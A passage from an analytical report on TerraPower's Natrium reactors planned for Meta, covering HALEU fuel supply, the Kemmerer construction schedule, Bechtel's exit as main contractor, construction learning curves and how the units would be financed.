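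A thief would still need an enrichment plant to turn HALEU into the material normally used in weapons. The used fuel contains plutonium, but the fuel is intensely radioactive, and separating the plutonium would require a reprocessing plant, which Natrium does not need. At an American site the main concern is theft, which guards and careful accounting can make very difficult. The risk is greater if TerraPower's success encourages more countries to enrich uranium to HALEU levels.

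### Signs to watch for Meta's units

Kemmerer gives a rough timetable for judging progress on Meta's first two units.

| Public sign | Date at Kemmerer | Time since the previous sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plan telling the NRC what TerraPower intends to file | June 2021 | – |
| Request for a readiness assessment | October 2023 | 29 months |
| Construction permit application | March 2024 | 5 months |
| Docketing | May 2024 | 8 weeks |
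| Draft environmental statement | June 2025 | 13 months |
| Final safety evaluation | December 2025 | Over 5 months |
| Commission's vote on the permit | March 2026 | 3 months |

The plan could come much closer to the application this time, because TerraPower has already done most of the preparatory work on the design. A letter of intent that names a site would be better evidence of a coming application than another general report on the two-unit plant. A request for a readiness assessment would be stronger evidence still, since TerraPower would need a nearly complete draft application to submit.

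Docketing starts the NRC's review clock and opens the period in which opponents can ask for a hearing. If the staff refused to docket the application, or took much longer than eight weeks to decide, the most likely reason would be missing information. Later warning signs would include a revised schedule, repeated requests for the same analysis, and a major change to the design at Kemmerer.

Even with a permit, Meta's reactors might not be built. Dow has a permit for its Texas site, but Martucci reported that the company had not made a final decision to build and was not expected to make one before 2028.

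## Obtaining the fuel

Natrium's small, fast-neutron core needs HALEU, which is richer in uranium-235 than ordinary reactor fuel. The only American plant making HALEU produces less than a twentieth of one core's worth per year.

### From ore to a loaded core

In an environmental study of a plan to acquire up to 290 tonnes of HALEU, the Department of Energy (2024) described the steps in producing it. After mining, a conversion plant combines the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns into a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant usually spins this gas in centrifuges. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier and drift outwards, which leaves the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect many in a cascade.

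Making a kilogram of HALEU enriched to nearly 20% takes roughly 40 kg of natural uranium. Enriching the uranium to 5% accounts for about three-quarters of the enrichment work, so a HALEU plant needs far fewer centrifuges if it starts with ordinary reactor fuel material already enriched to that level.

Another plant then has to remove the fluorine, a step called deconversion, and turn the uranium into metal. Finally, a fabrication plant alloys the metal with zirconium and makes it into fuel assemblies. TerraPower needs each step to handle uranium at HALEU enrichment, but most existing American fuel plants are licensed only for lower levels.

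### How much uranium the reactors need

TerraPower's construction permit application did not state how much fresh uranium Kemmerer Unit 1 would need each year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Environmental Impact Statement for the Construction Permit Application for Kemmerer Power Station* gives a figure of 27 new assemblies a year, a sixth of the core, and estimates the annual uranium requirement at 2 tonnes. That estimate is rough because it comes from multiplying four shipments by half a tonne each.

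Edwin Lyman, the physicist who criticised the Kemmerer permit, estimated that the first core would need 15–20 tonnes of fuel and that reloads would need 3.6 tonnes a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials used his figures in *ASP Isotopes to provide HALEU to TerraPower* (2024). A sixth of the first core would be 2.5–3.3 tonnes, which falls between the two reload estimates of 2 and 3.6 tonnes. At 2 tonnes a year, each kilogram would have to release about 142 megawatt-days of heat, more than twice what a modern pressurised-water reactor gets from its fuel. At 3.6 tonnes, it would have to release about 79 megawatt-days. The higher estimate is therefore safer for planning, at least until TerraPower has a longer-lasting fuel.

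| Reactors | First cores | Reloads each year |
|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer Unit 1 | 15–20 tonnes | 2–3.6 tonnes |
| Meta's first two units | 30–40 tonnes | 4–7.2 tonnes |
| All eight Meta units | 120–160 tonnes | 16–29 tonnes |
| Kemmerer and all eight | 135–180 tonnes | 18–32 tonnes |

Centrus Energy, which runs the plant in Piketon, Ohio, had made more than 1,900 kg of HALEU by mid-June 2026, including 900 kg in the previous year. According to Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026), these are weights of uranium hexafluoride, about a third of which is fluorine. The 1,900 kg therefore contains roughly 1,280 kg of uranium, less than a tenth of what a reactor's first core needs. At 900 kg of uranium hexafluoride a year, Centrus would need 25 to 33 years to enrich enough for one first core.

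### How losing Russian fuel delayed Kemmerer

TerraPower originally planned to start Kemmerer Unit 1 on Russian fuel in 2028. Tenex, a Russian state company, was the only commercial supplier of HALEU. TerraPower had also partnered with Centrus in 2020 on a demonstration cascade of 16 centrifuges, which they hoped would produce HALEU by 2022.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, TerraPower decided not to use Russian fuel. Levesque cited "business reasons and public acceptance reasons" in Power Magazine's *160 Days to Fission*, an article that TerraPower sponsored. Centrus was running late and did not start production until October 2023. In December 2022 TerraPower announced a delay, which Nuclear News attributed to the lack of fuel, and the target moved to 2030. A 2024 American law bans imports of Russian enriched uranium, with exemptions that run out at the end of 2027.

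The fuel shortage may not explain the whole two-year delay. TerraPower did not officially start building the plant until April 2026, so it would probably have missed 2028 even with Russian fuel in storage, unless the shortage had led it to slow other work. But the shortage alone would have been enough to stop the plant from opening in 2028. Even before the invasion, it was clear that TerraPower had only one supplier that could deliver in time, and that its alternative was a small demonstration project that had yet to produce any fuel.

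### Where new supply could come from

TerraPower has since spread its fuel plans over several companies and the government.

| Source | What it would provide | Planned capacity and date | TerraPower's public agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrus, Ohio | Enrichment | 12 tonnes a year, first part by 2029 | Memorandum of understanding, 2023 |
| Energy Department reserves | Enriched uranium | About 21 tonnes, shared among developers | Conditional commitment, 2025 |
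| ASP Isotopes, South Africa | Enrichment | About 15 tonnes a year, from 2028 | Two supply contracts |
| Framatome, Washington state | Uranium metal | Pilot line complete, no date for full scale | Development agreement, 2024 |
| Global Nuclear Fuel, North Carolina | Finished fuel | About 18 tonnes a year, not yet licensed | Joint project, 2022 |

Only Centrus's enrichment plant is already operating. In June 2026 the company signed a contract with the Energy Department that pays it up to $900 million as it builds commercial capacity and requires it to deliver 1 tonne of HALEU by March 2032. Power Magazine's *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract, Pivots Sole U.S. HALEU Cascade to Commercial* put the first stage of the expansion at 12 tonnes a year, double what was planned earlier.

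At the existing cascade's rate, making 12 tonnes a year would take about 210 to 320 centrifuges, plus more to produce the ordinary enriched uranium that feeds them. Centrus shipped the first new centrifuge in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026). It is selling the existing cascade's output commercially for the first time. Hupp's *What Centrus Energy (LEU) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that chief executive Amir Vexler would not name the customer. Vexler also said that reactor developers were making firmer commitments, but had not brought their demand forward enough to change the pace of the expansion.

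TerraPower will have to compete for Centrus's output. In September Centrus signed multi-year contracts with Radiant and with Antares, another developer of small reactors. The Energy Department has options on a further 10 tonnes at $17 million a tonne. At that price, the first core of a Natrium unit would cost $255–340 million, not counting conversion to metal, and reloads would cost about $12–22 per megawatt-hour. American nuclear plants usually spend about $5 or $6 per megawatt-hour on fuel in total. A commercial buyer might pay more than the department, which is also helping to pay for Centrus's plant.

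The contract was one of three $900 million awards that the department announced in January 2026, days before the Meta agreement. General Matter, a start-up planning an enrichment plant in Kentucky, won another for HALEU. The French-owned company Orano won the third for ordinary enriched uranium, which HALEU producers could use only as feed. The department wants new capacity and pays the companies as they reach milestones, but the awards don't add any capacity by themselves.

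The department's own reserves could provide fuel sooner. In April 2025 it conditionally committed fuel to TerraPower and four other companies, and said it would take the material from the nuclear weapons agency's stockpiles and other reserves. Utility Dive (2025) reported that Congress had told the department to make at least 21 tonnes available by June 2026. That is barely more than one Natrium core holds, and the department has since promised some of its material to four more recipients, including NASA. Kairos Power turned its commitment into a contract in January 2026. TerraPower does not appear to have announced a contract or an amount.

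### The South African plant

TerraPower's firmest contracts are with ASP Isotopes, its least proven supplier. ASP Isotopes agreed to provide the initial fuel for Kemmerer and, separately, up to 150 tonnes over ten years from 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Companies join forces for possible US HALEU project*. TerraPower agreed to lend some of the money to build the enrichment plant at the Pelindaba nuclear site near Pretoria.

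That plant does not exist yet. *ASP Isotopes subsidiary partners with Necsa to produce HALEU nuclear fuel* (Burger, 2026) described a "pre-implementation services" contract between an ASP subsidiary and South Africa's state nuclear corporation, which runs the site. Nuclear Engineering International's *QLE targets European HALEU supply* reported that the subsidiary had built a HALEU test facility there, but that the commercial plant was still only planned. Deliveries in 2028 look very optimistic, because the company was still arranging preparatory work in March 2026.

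The technology adds to the doubt. ASP's newer method uses lasers to ionise atoms of one isotope so that it can separate them from the rest. The company has used the method on ytterbium for cancer treatment, which needs far less material than a reactor does. When TerraPower announced its plans in 2024, nobody had used lasers to enrich uranium for a commercial market, as Nuclear News' *TerraPower plans to invest in South African HALEU laser enrichment technology* pointed out.

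South Africa also had no nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States at the time. American companies generally need one before they can export uranium to a country, so ASP might have to find its feed elsewhere.

Levesque told Power Magazine in January 2026 that TerraPower had done "serious technical due diligence" and that ASP would support its schedule. TerraPower has probably seen test results that outsiders have not, but it has also lent ASP money, which gives it good reason to sound confident. If ASP is late, TerraPower will need most of the Energy Department's reserve, or several sources at once, to load fuel at Kemmerer in 2030.

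### Turning gas into metal and fuel pins

In November 2025 Framatome, a French nuclear supplier, made its first metal "pucks" for TerraPower at Richland, Washington. It used depleted uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. TerraPower (2025) said the same process would work at higher enrichment. The chemistry should be the same, but a HALEU plant, which Framatome has yet to build, has to handle smaller batches and use equipment shaped to prevent an accidental chain reaction.

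Its pilot line starts with uranium oxide, so another line must first convert the enriched gas to oxide. Vexler said in May 2026 that this step, HALEU deconversion, "does not exist commercially". Centrus and Oklo are considering a joint venture to provide it. The venture might also help TerraPower, although it would presumably serve Oklo first.

Global Nuclear Fuel, a joint venture led by GE, would make the finished assemblies in Wilmington, North Carolina. It already produces ordinary fuel there and plans a separate building for Natrium fuel. TerraPower and the Energy Department would share the cost of more than $200 million. The company's licence covers only uranium enriched to no more than 5%, and in October 2025 it still lacked permission to make Natrium fuel. Waiting for NRC approval could delay production even after the building is finished and HALEU metal is available.

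The plant would process an average of 18 tonnes a year, including some depleted uranium, according to the *Environmental Report Supplement for Global Nuclear Fuel-Americas, LLC Natrium Fuel Fabrication Facility* (2023), which the consulting firm SC&A prepared for the company. At that rate, a first core would take about a year to make, so production would have to start by 2029 for Kemmerer to load fuel in 2030. Reloads for Kemmerer and all eight Meta units would require the plant's full output on the lowest estimate and the output of nearly two such plants on the highest. Levesque has said TerraPower will have to expand fuel manufacturing as it builds more units.

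### Whether anyone has ordered fuel for Meta's units

No public fuel contract names Meta's reactors. In January 2026 Levesque described a closely managed plan for Kemmerer's first core, but for later units he spoke only of needing "lots of capacity and a diverse supply chain". A delivery of HALEU to Kemmerer would show that the supply chain works, but it would not provide any fuel for Meta's reactors.

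ASP's ten-year contract for 150 tonnes comes closest to supplying Meta's reactors. Kemmerer's reloads would use at most 36 tonnes, leaving enough for the first cores of Meta's first two units and several years of reloads, but not for the first cores of all eight. Even at full planned capacity from the start of 2029 to the end of 2034, ASP and Centrus would together make 162 tonnes. Kemmerer and Meta's eight units would need 135–180 tonnes for their first cores alone, and Centrus has other customers. The 2035 target therefore depends on further enrichment capacity, perhaps from General Matter or a larger Centrus plant.

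The first two units have a better chance, but TerraPower needs to order soon. For a unit to start in early 2032 and load fuel a year earlier, as planned at Kemmerer, the Wilmington plant would need the metal by about the beginning of 2030. Centrus expects its first new capacity about three years after its January 2026 award. An order placed in 2027 would leave little time unless a supplier had uncommitted HALEU to sell.

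Oklo's agreement with Centrus is an example of the kind of fuel deal to look for. Centrus is to supply fuel for up to five Oklo reactors, with deliveries from 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). Oklo can also spend Meta's prepayment on fuel, but neither Meta nor TerraPower has said that TerraPower can use Meta's development money that way. Vexler says large data centre companies are pressing to secure fuel before their projects reach a final investment decision, so Meta might insist on a similar arrangement.

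A convincing fuel order for Meta's first two units would be a binding contract for at least 30 tonnes, with advance payment and delivery around 2030. The supplier's plant would need to be running or well into construction. TerraPower would then need matching contracts for metal and fabrication. Another memorandum of understanding would add little. If TerraPower has no such order by the end of 2027, a 2032 start will probably depend on the government releasing more of its reserves.

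## Building the first plant and then Meta's two units

TerraPower has fuel on order, but it would still have to build two Natrium reactors for Meta, and it has never finished one. Its progress on the first plant, at Kemmerer, is the best guide to how long Meta's two units will take. In autumn 2026, crews there were excavating and starting on the foundations, and TerraPower was looking for a new main contractor.

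### Two starts of construction

TerraPower has announced the start of construction at Kemmerer twice. The first time was on 10 June 2024, almost two years before it had a construction permit for the reactor (TerraPower, 2024). Bechtel, the American engineering company that was then TerraPower's main contractor, began with support buildings. These include the Sodium Test and Fill Facility, where engineers will test the plant's sodium systems, and a training centre for operators. Bechtel started the training centre in August 2025 and expected it to take about 14 months, according to ENR's *Training Center Rises at Advanced Wyoming Nuclear Power Plant Site*.

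The second construction start came on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after the NRC voted to grant the permit. TerraPower (2026) said it was mobilising about 1,600 workers, but it expects that many only at the busiest point. News From The States visited the site the day before the start and found earthmovers shaping bare ground where the reactor will stand.

Bechtel had begun foundation work by September, and *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reported that site work was continuing. Gates showed the governors of Utah, Idaho and Wyoming around the site in October (Winslow, 2026, *Utah, Idaho and Wyoming's governors tour a nuclear power plant under construction*). TerraPower does not appear to have poured any concrete for the reactor itself yet.

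Announcements about this project can overstate progress. In April, Bechtel (2026) said its teams had completed early works "including the Test and Fill Facility", but five months later it said it had finished only the building's exterior and would stay in Kemmerer to complete the rest.

### Who makes the parts

The largest components take years to make, so TerraPower chose most of their suppliers before it had a permit.

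| Part | Supplier | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Heat exchanger inside the reactor vessel (design) | BWXT Canada | August 2023 |
| Sodium pumps | Hayward Tyler | February 2024 |
| Seismic isolation equipment | GERB | February 2024 |
| Reactor vessel | HD Hyundai | December 2024 |
| Guard vessel, core barrel and internal supports | Doosan Enerbility | December 2024 |
| Reactor head | Equipos Nucleares | December 2024 |
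| Rotating plug in the top of the reactor | Marmen | December 2024 |
| Control rod drives (design) | BWXT Canada | August 2026 |

HD Hyundai is a shipbuilding group, separate from the Hyundai company that TerraPower has chosen to build later units.

In July 2025 TerraPower (2025) said it had "secured 100% of the long-lead items", the parts that take longest to obtain. For some of them, it had only picked a supplier. Doosan's first contract, in December 2024, was to review whether its parts could be manufactured as designed. Doosan signed the contract to make them in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Doosan Enerbility contracted for Natrium components* (2026). One of those parts is the guard vessel, which surrounds the reactor vessel, so a late delivery could hold up much of the work inside the reactor building.

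Ten days later TerraPower (2026) announced 12 more awards, seven of them for design work, including the control rod drives and a tank for storing fuel outside the reactor vessel. TerraPower can finish the design during construction, but a late change can mean rebuilding parts that crews have already installed.

### What the 2030 and 2031 dates mean

TerraPower still says the Kemmerer project will be complete in 2030, when the plant is due to load fuel. Its in-service date is 2031, when it is due to start supplying the grid. The company's chief operating officer, Eric Williams, explained the difference in an interview that the nuclear blogger Dan Yurman summarised before the NRC granted the permit. Williams said TerraPower planned to pour the first nuclear concrete by 2027 and then spend 36 months preparing to load fuel.

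According to Power Magazine, TerraPower's subsidiary told the NRC that it expected to complete construction by February 2031, a date that is harder to reconcile with the other two. The NRC will not let operators load fuel until the plant is essentially built, so finishing that late would push fuel loading into 2031 as well. February 2031 may be a cautious deadline, since a developer that misses the completion date in its permit has to ask for an extension.

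The time Kemmerer will need to start up after fuel loading is also uncertain. Vogtle 3, a conventional reactor in Georgia, took nine and a half months from the start of fuel loading to commercial operation. Russia's sodium-cooled BN-800 took 28 months from its first chain reaction, partly because of problems with its fuel. Kemmerer can meet its 2031 date at Vogtle 3's pace but not at BN-800's.

News From The States also reported that the plant would take 42 months to build, with completion in 2031, but did not say when the 42 months start. They probably start with the first nuclear concrete, because counting back from February 2031 gives August 2027, close to the planned date for that concrete. Counting from the official start in April 2026 would instead put completion in October 2029. The 42 months would therefore exclude about 16 months of excavation and preparation after the official start,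 and the whole job takes 58 months.

The NRC approved TerraPower's construction permit in March 2026, more than half a year sooner than the company expected, yet the planned start of commercial operation has slipped from 2030 to 2031. According to Power Magazine, TerraPower expected in February 2025 to receive NRC approval in late 2026, start nuclear construction in early 2027, and both load fuel and begin commercial operation in 2030. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* put the 2030 completion date three years behind the Energy Department's original target. The fuel shortage explains much of the earlier delay. Since the permit was issued, the unfinished design, late manufacturing orders and lack of a full construction contract seem to be limiting progress more than the regulator is.

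### Bechtel's departure

TerraPower named Bechtel as its partner in its 2020 application for federal money. When construction officially started in April 2026, Bechtel described itself as the project's engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contractor and promised "execution certainty", but it left the project less than five months later.

Bechtel's split with TerraPower became public through a notice that American employers have to file before large layoffs. Thibault (2026) reported in *Bechtel splits with Bill Gates-backed Natrium nuclear project, files layoff notice* that Bechtel had told the state of Virginia it could not agree with TerraPower on how to move to the next phase. The notice covered about 200 employees based at Bechtel's headquarters in Reston, with layoffs to start around 16 November.

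Bechtel played down the job losses. Its spokeswoman, Molly Edwards, said the staff would move to other nuclear projects and that the company did not expect "any actual layoffs", according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026). She said Bechtel had done its work at Kemmerer, including placing major orders and starting foundation work, "under an earlier phase of the contract, prior to full EPC scope". Bechtel will finish the Test and Fill Facility and help with the handover.

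TerraPower said it would rebid the engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contract and that construction would "maintain its current schedule". In the meantime, it is relying on the subcontractors already at Kemmerer and on "EPC support services from commercial-grade firms".

Edwards's account means that TerraPower declared construction under way before any contractor had taken on the full job of building the plant. Neither company has said what they disagreed about, but price and responsibility for overruns are the most likely subjects because a full EPC contract has to settle both. The timing may also be relevant, since TerraPower had chosen Hyundai Engineering & Construction for up to eight later units five weeks before the split became public. A contractor might accept a risky first plant in the hope of building the later ones. Bechtel no longer had that prospect, though there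 is no direct evidence that this caused the split.

TerraPower's promise to keep to the schedule is believable for the next few months, because excavation needs no nuclear specialist and the firms doing it are already on site. But "commercial-grade" in the nuclear industry normally describes work done to ordinary industrial standards, and the concrete and steel that protect the reactor need a stricter quality programme, with records the NRC can inspect. TerraPower therefore needs a qualified builder by the time it pours nuclear concrete in 2027. Bidders will want months to study an unfinished design before they offer a price, and the winner will then need to negotiate terms, hire staff and move onto the site.

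Vogtle's owners also changed contractors, bringing in Bechtel in 2017 after the reactor supplier, Westinghouse, had gone bankrupt with both units half built. They then expected to finish the units in November 2021 and November 2022, but missed those dates by 20 and 17 months. TerraPower is changing contractors at a much better time, because the new one will have far less completed work to inspect and redo. But it has lost the only contractor to have completed American power reactors this century.

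TerraPower does not appear to have named a successor by early December. Hyundai and KBR are obvious candidates. KBR, an American engineering firm, formed an alliance with TerraPower in March 2025 to set up a repeatable way to contract for later plants, according to ENR's *TerraPower Begins Construction on First US Commercial-Scale Advanced Nuclear Reactor*. If TerraPower still has no EPC contractor in mid-2027, the 2031 date will be very hard to keep.

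### Housing the workers

The split has already affected Kemmerer. The city had 2,415 residents at the 2020 census and could receive more than 1,600 construction workers. Bechtel was considering about seven proposals for temporary housing when it left, according to *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026). The mayor, Robert Bowen, understood that Bechtel would pass the proposals to its successor, but nobody had confirmed this.

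One bidder, Target Logistics Management, has an option to lease more than 70 acres of city land. In October the council extended the option to 8 December. If there is no decision by then, the council will have to vote to extend the option again. The zoning board has also approved workers' housing on private land, but the permit doesn't require the owners to build any.

City officials see a large camp as a fallback and hope that existing homes, new houses and trailer parks will meet most of the demand for housing. They expect about a quarter of the workforce, or 400 people, to live in recreational vehicles. One trailer park was about to finish 83 new hookups. Homeowners near the city's site oppose a camp. Two other large projects in the region, a data centre and a helium plant, will also need workers and housing for them.

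TerraPower has time to solve the housing problem, since excavation needs far fewer workers than the peak of construction. A shortage would matter more from 2028, when a new contractor would be trying to recruit hundreds of specialists to a remote and windy town. The same problem could arise with Meta's units if TerraPower chooses another small community.

### Counting back from 2032

Kemmerer's figures allow a rough check of the date for Meta's first two units. If the NRC takes 24 months to review the construction permit application and the plant takes 42 months to build, the total is 66 months. TerraPower would then have to apply by about the middle of 2027 for a unit to be in service at the end of 2032. For the start of 2032, it needed to apply by the middle of 2026, and it had not yet named a site.

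| Review | Building | Latest application for service at the start of 2032 | Latest application for service at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 42 months | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 |
| 18 months | 42 months | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 18 months | 36 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 24 months | 58 months | March 2025 | February 2026 |
| 18 months | 58 months | September 2025 | August 2026 |

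A faster review saves six months, but building at Kemmerer's planned pace, counted from the official start, adds 16 months. Every date in the last two rows has already passed.

TerraPower could recover much of that loss by clearing and excavating the site during the review, which NRC rules allow before a construction permit is issued. Crews could then be ready to pour concrete soon after the vote. But someone would have to pay for the excavation before knowing whether the NRC would approve the reactor, and neither company has said whether Meta's money for early development could cover it. Excavation during the review would be a strong sign that the two companies were serious about the 2032 date.

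The table also leaves out the work before an application. TerraPower chose Kemmerer in November 2021 and applied 28 months later. It spent much of that time on the design, which it can reuse, but it still needs to drill and survey the new site. If it chose a site in January 2027 and halved the preparation to 14 months, it would apply in March 2028. An 18-month review and a 42-month build would then put the first unit in service in March 2033. TerraPower could still reach 2032 by preparing the application in less than a year, or by building the second plant faster than it plans to build the first.

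These dates are for one unit. Builders usually stagger paired units so that crews can move from the first to the second. Vogtle 4 entered service nine months after Vogtle 3. With a similar gap, Meta's second unit would enter service in the year after the first.

### Starting before Kemmerer has run

For Meta's units to enter service at the end of 2032, crews would have to pour the first concrete in mid-2029. At that point, Kemmerer would have no fuel in its core and probably no operating licence. TerraPower could apply lessons from two years of construction, such as which parts fitted badly and which jobs took longer than planned, but it would have no operating experience.

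Kemmerer might have run for one to two years by the time Meta's first unit started. If it refuels every 24 months, the interval TerraPower's engineers assumed in their Gulf Coast study, it would not yet have refuelled. That lack of experience would be important because moving fuel under opaque sodium is one of the harder jobs in a plant like this. If a fault were found in Kemmerer's first year, Meta's units would already be nearly complete and expensive to change.

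Meta could wait for a year of operating evidence from Kemmerer before concrete is poured for its first two units. If Kemmerer entered service in mid-2031, a 42-month build would then deliver those units at the end of 2035. This order would be safer, but the six further units would miss their 2035 target by years.

To deliver all eight reactors by the end of 2035, TerraPower would have to build most of them at the same time. It could, for example, start a pair every year.

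| Units | First concrete | In service |
|---|---|---|
| First two units | Mid-2029 | End of 2032 |
| Next pair | Mid-2030 | End of 2033 |
| Next pair | Mid-2031 | End of 2034 |
| Last pair | Mid-2032 | End of 2035 |

All eight of Meta's units would be under construction in the second half of 2032. TerraPower would have started the last pair before any of the others had produced electricity. If each unit needed as many workers as Kemmerer at its peak, the eight would employ 12,800 people, though the peaks would not all coincide and each pair could share crews. The factories, which have not yet delivered a reactor vessel, would have to deliver eight within a few years.

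Levesque told News From The States that he wants to build 10 to 12 units a year by the end of the 2030s. China, the world's fastest builder of reactors, connected eight to the grid in 2015, its busiest year of that decade. Natrium units are about a third the size of most of those, which should help, but the target is still very ambitious.

### Whether repetition makes reactors faster and cheaper

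TerraPower argues that it will build faster as its crews and suppliers gain practice. Bechtel made the same argument in April, saying that standard designs and careful planning would cut costs and shorten schedules, but it gave no measurements. Large water-cooled reactors have a mixed record on this.

| Reactors, in the order their builders started them | Design | Months from first concrete to commercial operation |
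|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | AP1000 | 125, 125 |
| Sanmen 1 and 2, China | AP1000 | 113, 107 |
| Hanul 3 and 4, Hanbit 5 and 6, Hanul 5 and 6, South Korea | OPR-1000 | 61, 74, 59, 61, 58, 55 |
| Shin Kori 3 and 4, Shin Hanul 1 and 2, South Korea | APR1400 | 98, 120, 125, 130 |
| Fuqing 5 and 6, Zhangzhou 1 and 2, China | Hualong One | 69, 75, 63, 64 |

The second reactor at Vogtle took as long to build as the first, although crews got faster at particular jobs. They completed the main test of the heated plant before fuel loading in about six weeks on Vogtle 4, compared with about three months on Vogtle 3. Estimates put the second unit's cost about 20% below the first's. That is a worthwhile saving, but the owners built both units on the same site with many of the same workers.

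South Korea's OPR-1000 programme is the best case for building the same design repeatedly. The same companies built each unit, and the sixth in the table took 55 months compared with 61 for the first. Construction costs also fell by roughly 13% over about two decades, according to Korean industry figures. Outsiders have questioned the cost figures because no one audited them independently.

Engineers describe this kind of improvement with a learning curve, which assumes that the time falls by the same fraction, r, whenever the number of completed units doubles:

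time for unit n = time for unit 1 × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

The Korean construction times imply a reduction of about 4% with each doubling of the number of units built. If Kemmerer takes 58 months from its official start and Natrium improves at that rate, the third unit, the second of Meta's first pair, would take about 54 months. Reaching 42 months by then would require a reduction of about 18% per doubling. Digging before the permit is issued could shorten the schedule without any learning, so it is a more dependable way to save time than building experience.

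Korea's next design, the APR1400, showed the opposite trend, and each of the four units in the table took longer to build than the one before. Investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates, and the builders had to replace cables. Stricter safety demands and a government that wanted to phase out nuclear power added to the delays. Repeating a design helps only while the rules, the suppliers and the politics stay fairly stable.

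China took 69 and 75 months to build its first two Hualong One reactors at Fuqing, and 63 and 64 months to build the later pair at Zhangzhou. Experience at one site can apparently help at another. But China was building many reactors throughout this period, so its suppliers and crews stayed in practice. The United States has not had a steady reactor-building programme since the 1980s.

Natrium might do better than all of these. It is much smaller, its reactor works at low pressure, and crews can build the turbine hall separately. Levesque says it needs less steel and concrete, and so less labour and time. Among earlier sodium-cooled power reactors, France's 250 MWe Phénix took only about five years from the start of construction to first electricity, in 1973. But BN-600, BN-800, Superphénix and Monju each took between nine and just over eleven years. A small plant can also be slow to build.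 China's HTR-PM, a 210 MWe gas-cooled demonstration plant, took 11 years, more than twice as long as planned. These were first or nearly first attempts, and work on some stopped for lack of money, so they are a better guide to Kemmerer than to the eighth Meta unit, but they still make 42 months look very ambitious.

TerraPower is also giving up some of the conditions that helped elsewhere. Bechtel did the early work at Kemmerer, another contractor will probably finish it, and Hyundai may build Meta's units at a different site. Hyundai has relevant experience from helping to build the four Barakah reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Each took about eight and a half to nine years, with no clear improvement from first to last, though part of the delay at the first unit came after construction, while the operator prepared its staff to run it. TerraPower could preserve more of what it learns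 by hiring Hyundai for Kemmerer too, or by keeping its own supervisors and main suppliers from one plant to the next.

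## Paying for the reactors

Meta's first two units would probably cost at least $5 billion. TerraPower has announced about $1.5 billion of private investment since 2022, and it needs much of that for Kemmerer Unit 1. Most of the money for Meta's reactors will therefore have to come from investors and lenders who have not yet committed to funding them.

### Who has put money into TerraPower

| Date | Source | Amount |
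|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | US Energy Department, through ARDP | Up to $2 billion, for Kemmerer only |
| August 2022 | SK, a South Korean conglomerate | $250 million |
| August 2022 | Bill Gates and others | At least $500 million |
| November 2022 | Additional investors, including the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and a company in the HD Hyundai group | $80 million |
| June 2025 | Nvidia's venture arm, Gates, HD Hyundai and others | $650 million |
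| January 2026 | Meta | Undisclosed |

The private rounds total $1.48 billion, but not all of it is for Kemmerer. TerraPower raised $830 million in 2022 and said the money would also support its work on cancer treatments and an experimental reactor that uses molten chloride salt (TerraPower, 2022). TerraPower (2025) said the next $650 million would support both Kemmerer and later plants.

Power Magazine put the private total since 2022 at more than $2.2 billion, about $700 million above the $1.48 billion figure. It appears to have counted $750 million twice. TerraPower (2022) announced that sum in August and included it in the $830 million it reported in November. Adding $750 million, $830 million and $650 million gives $2.23 billion. GeekWire reported that TerraPower had raised more than $1 billion before the 2025 round, which fits the lower total better. An unannounced investment could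 also explain the gap, but $1.48 billion is the safer figure.

TerraPower does not appear to have raised a new funding round or listed its shares in 2026. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, became an investor in January, but TerraPower (2026) said the utility's investment came through SK's earlier $250 million investment. SK sold or transferred part of its stake, so TerraPower probably received no new money. X-energy, the other developer that ARDP chose for a first plant, raised $1 billion by going public in April.

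Gates may matter more than any of these companies. He told CBS in June 2024 that he had invested more than $1 billion in TerraPower and was ready to invest billions more. His backing makes Kemmerer less likely to stop for lack of cash, but he has no known obligation to pay for Meta's units.

### The government's share of Kemmerer

ARDP pays half the cost of Kemmerer, up to $2 billion. *US cost-sharing thrusts next-gen nuclear into construction phase* (Shenk, 2026) reports that developers in the programme receive fixed payments as they complete agreed milestones. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, told Shenk that private investors probably would not have contributed without the public money.

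The limit matters because Kemmerer's cost has risen. At $4 billion, the government would pay $2 billion and TerraPower and its partners would pay the other $2 billion. At $6 billion, TerraPower and its partners would have to find $4 billion, more than two and a half times what TerraPower has announced raising since 2022. Paying for overruns at Kemmerer would leave TerraPower with less money for Meta's reactors.

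The Energy Department might raise the limit on TerraPower's award. In August 2026 it awarded X-energy another $1 billion for its Texas plant, on top of the original $1.2 billion. X-energy's chief executive told investors he was confident that the government would provide more if necessary, according to nuclear-news' *With federal funding windfall, X-energy advances small nuclear reactor* (2026), a repost of a Canary Media article. In September 2026, TerraPower's award was still "up to $2 billion".

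TerraPower may also recover some of its money by selling the Kemmerer plant. Levesque told Power Magazine in 2021 that TerraPower would own the plant during construction and might transfer it to PacifiCorp's local utility when commercial operation starts. TerraPower would bear the cost overruns if the sale price is fixed in advance, but otherwise PacifiCorp's customers could pay for some of them.

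### Estimates of what a unit costs

When TerraPower launched Natrium in August 2020, it told Reuters that the plants would cost about $1 billion each. In November 2021, Levesque put the cost of the first one at about $4 billion. The $4 billion also includes reactor design, licensing, the sodium test facility, fuel development and a fuel factory (Engineering News, 2026), so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Most of those extra costs should not recur for Meta's units.

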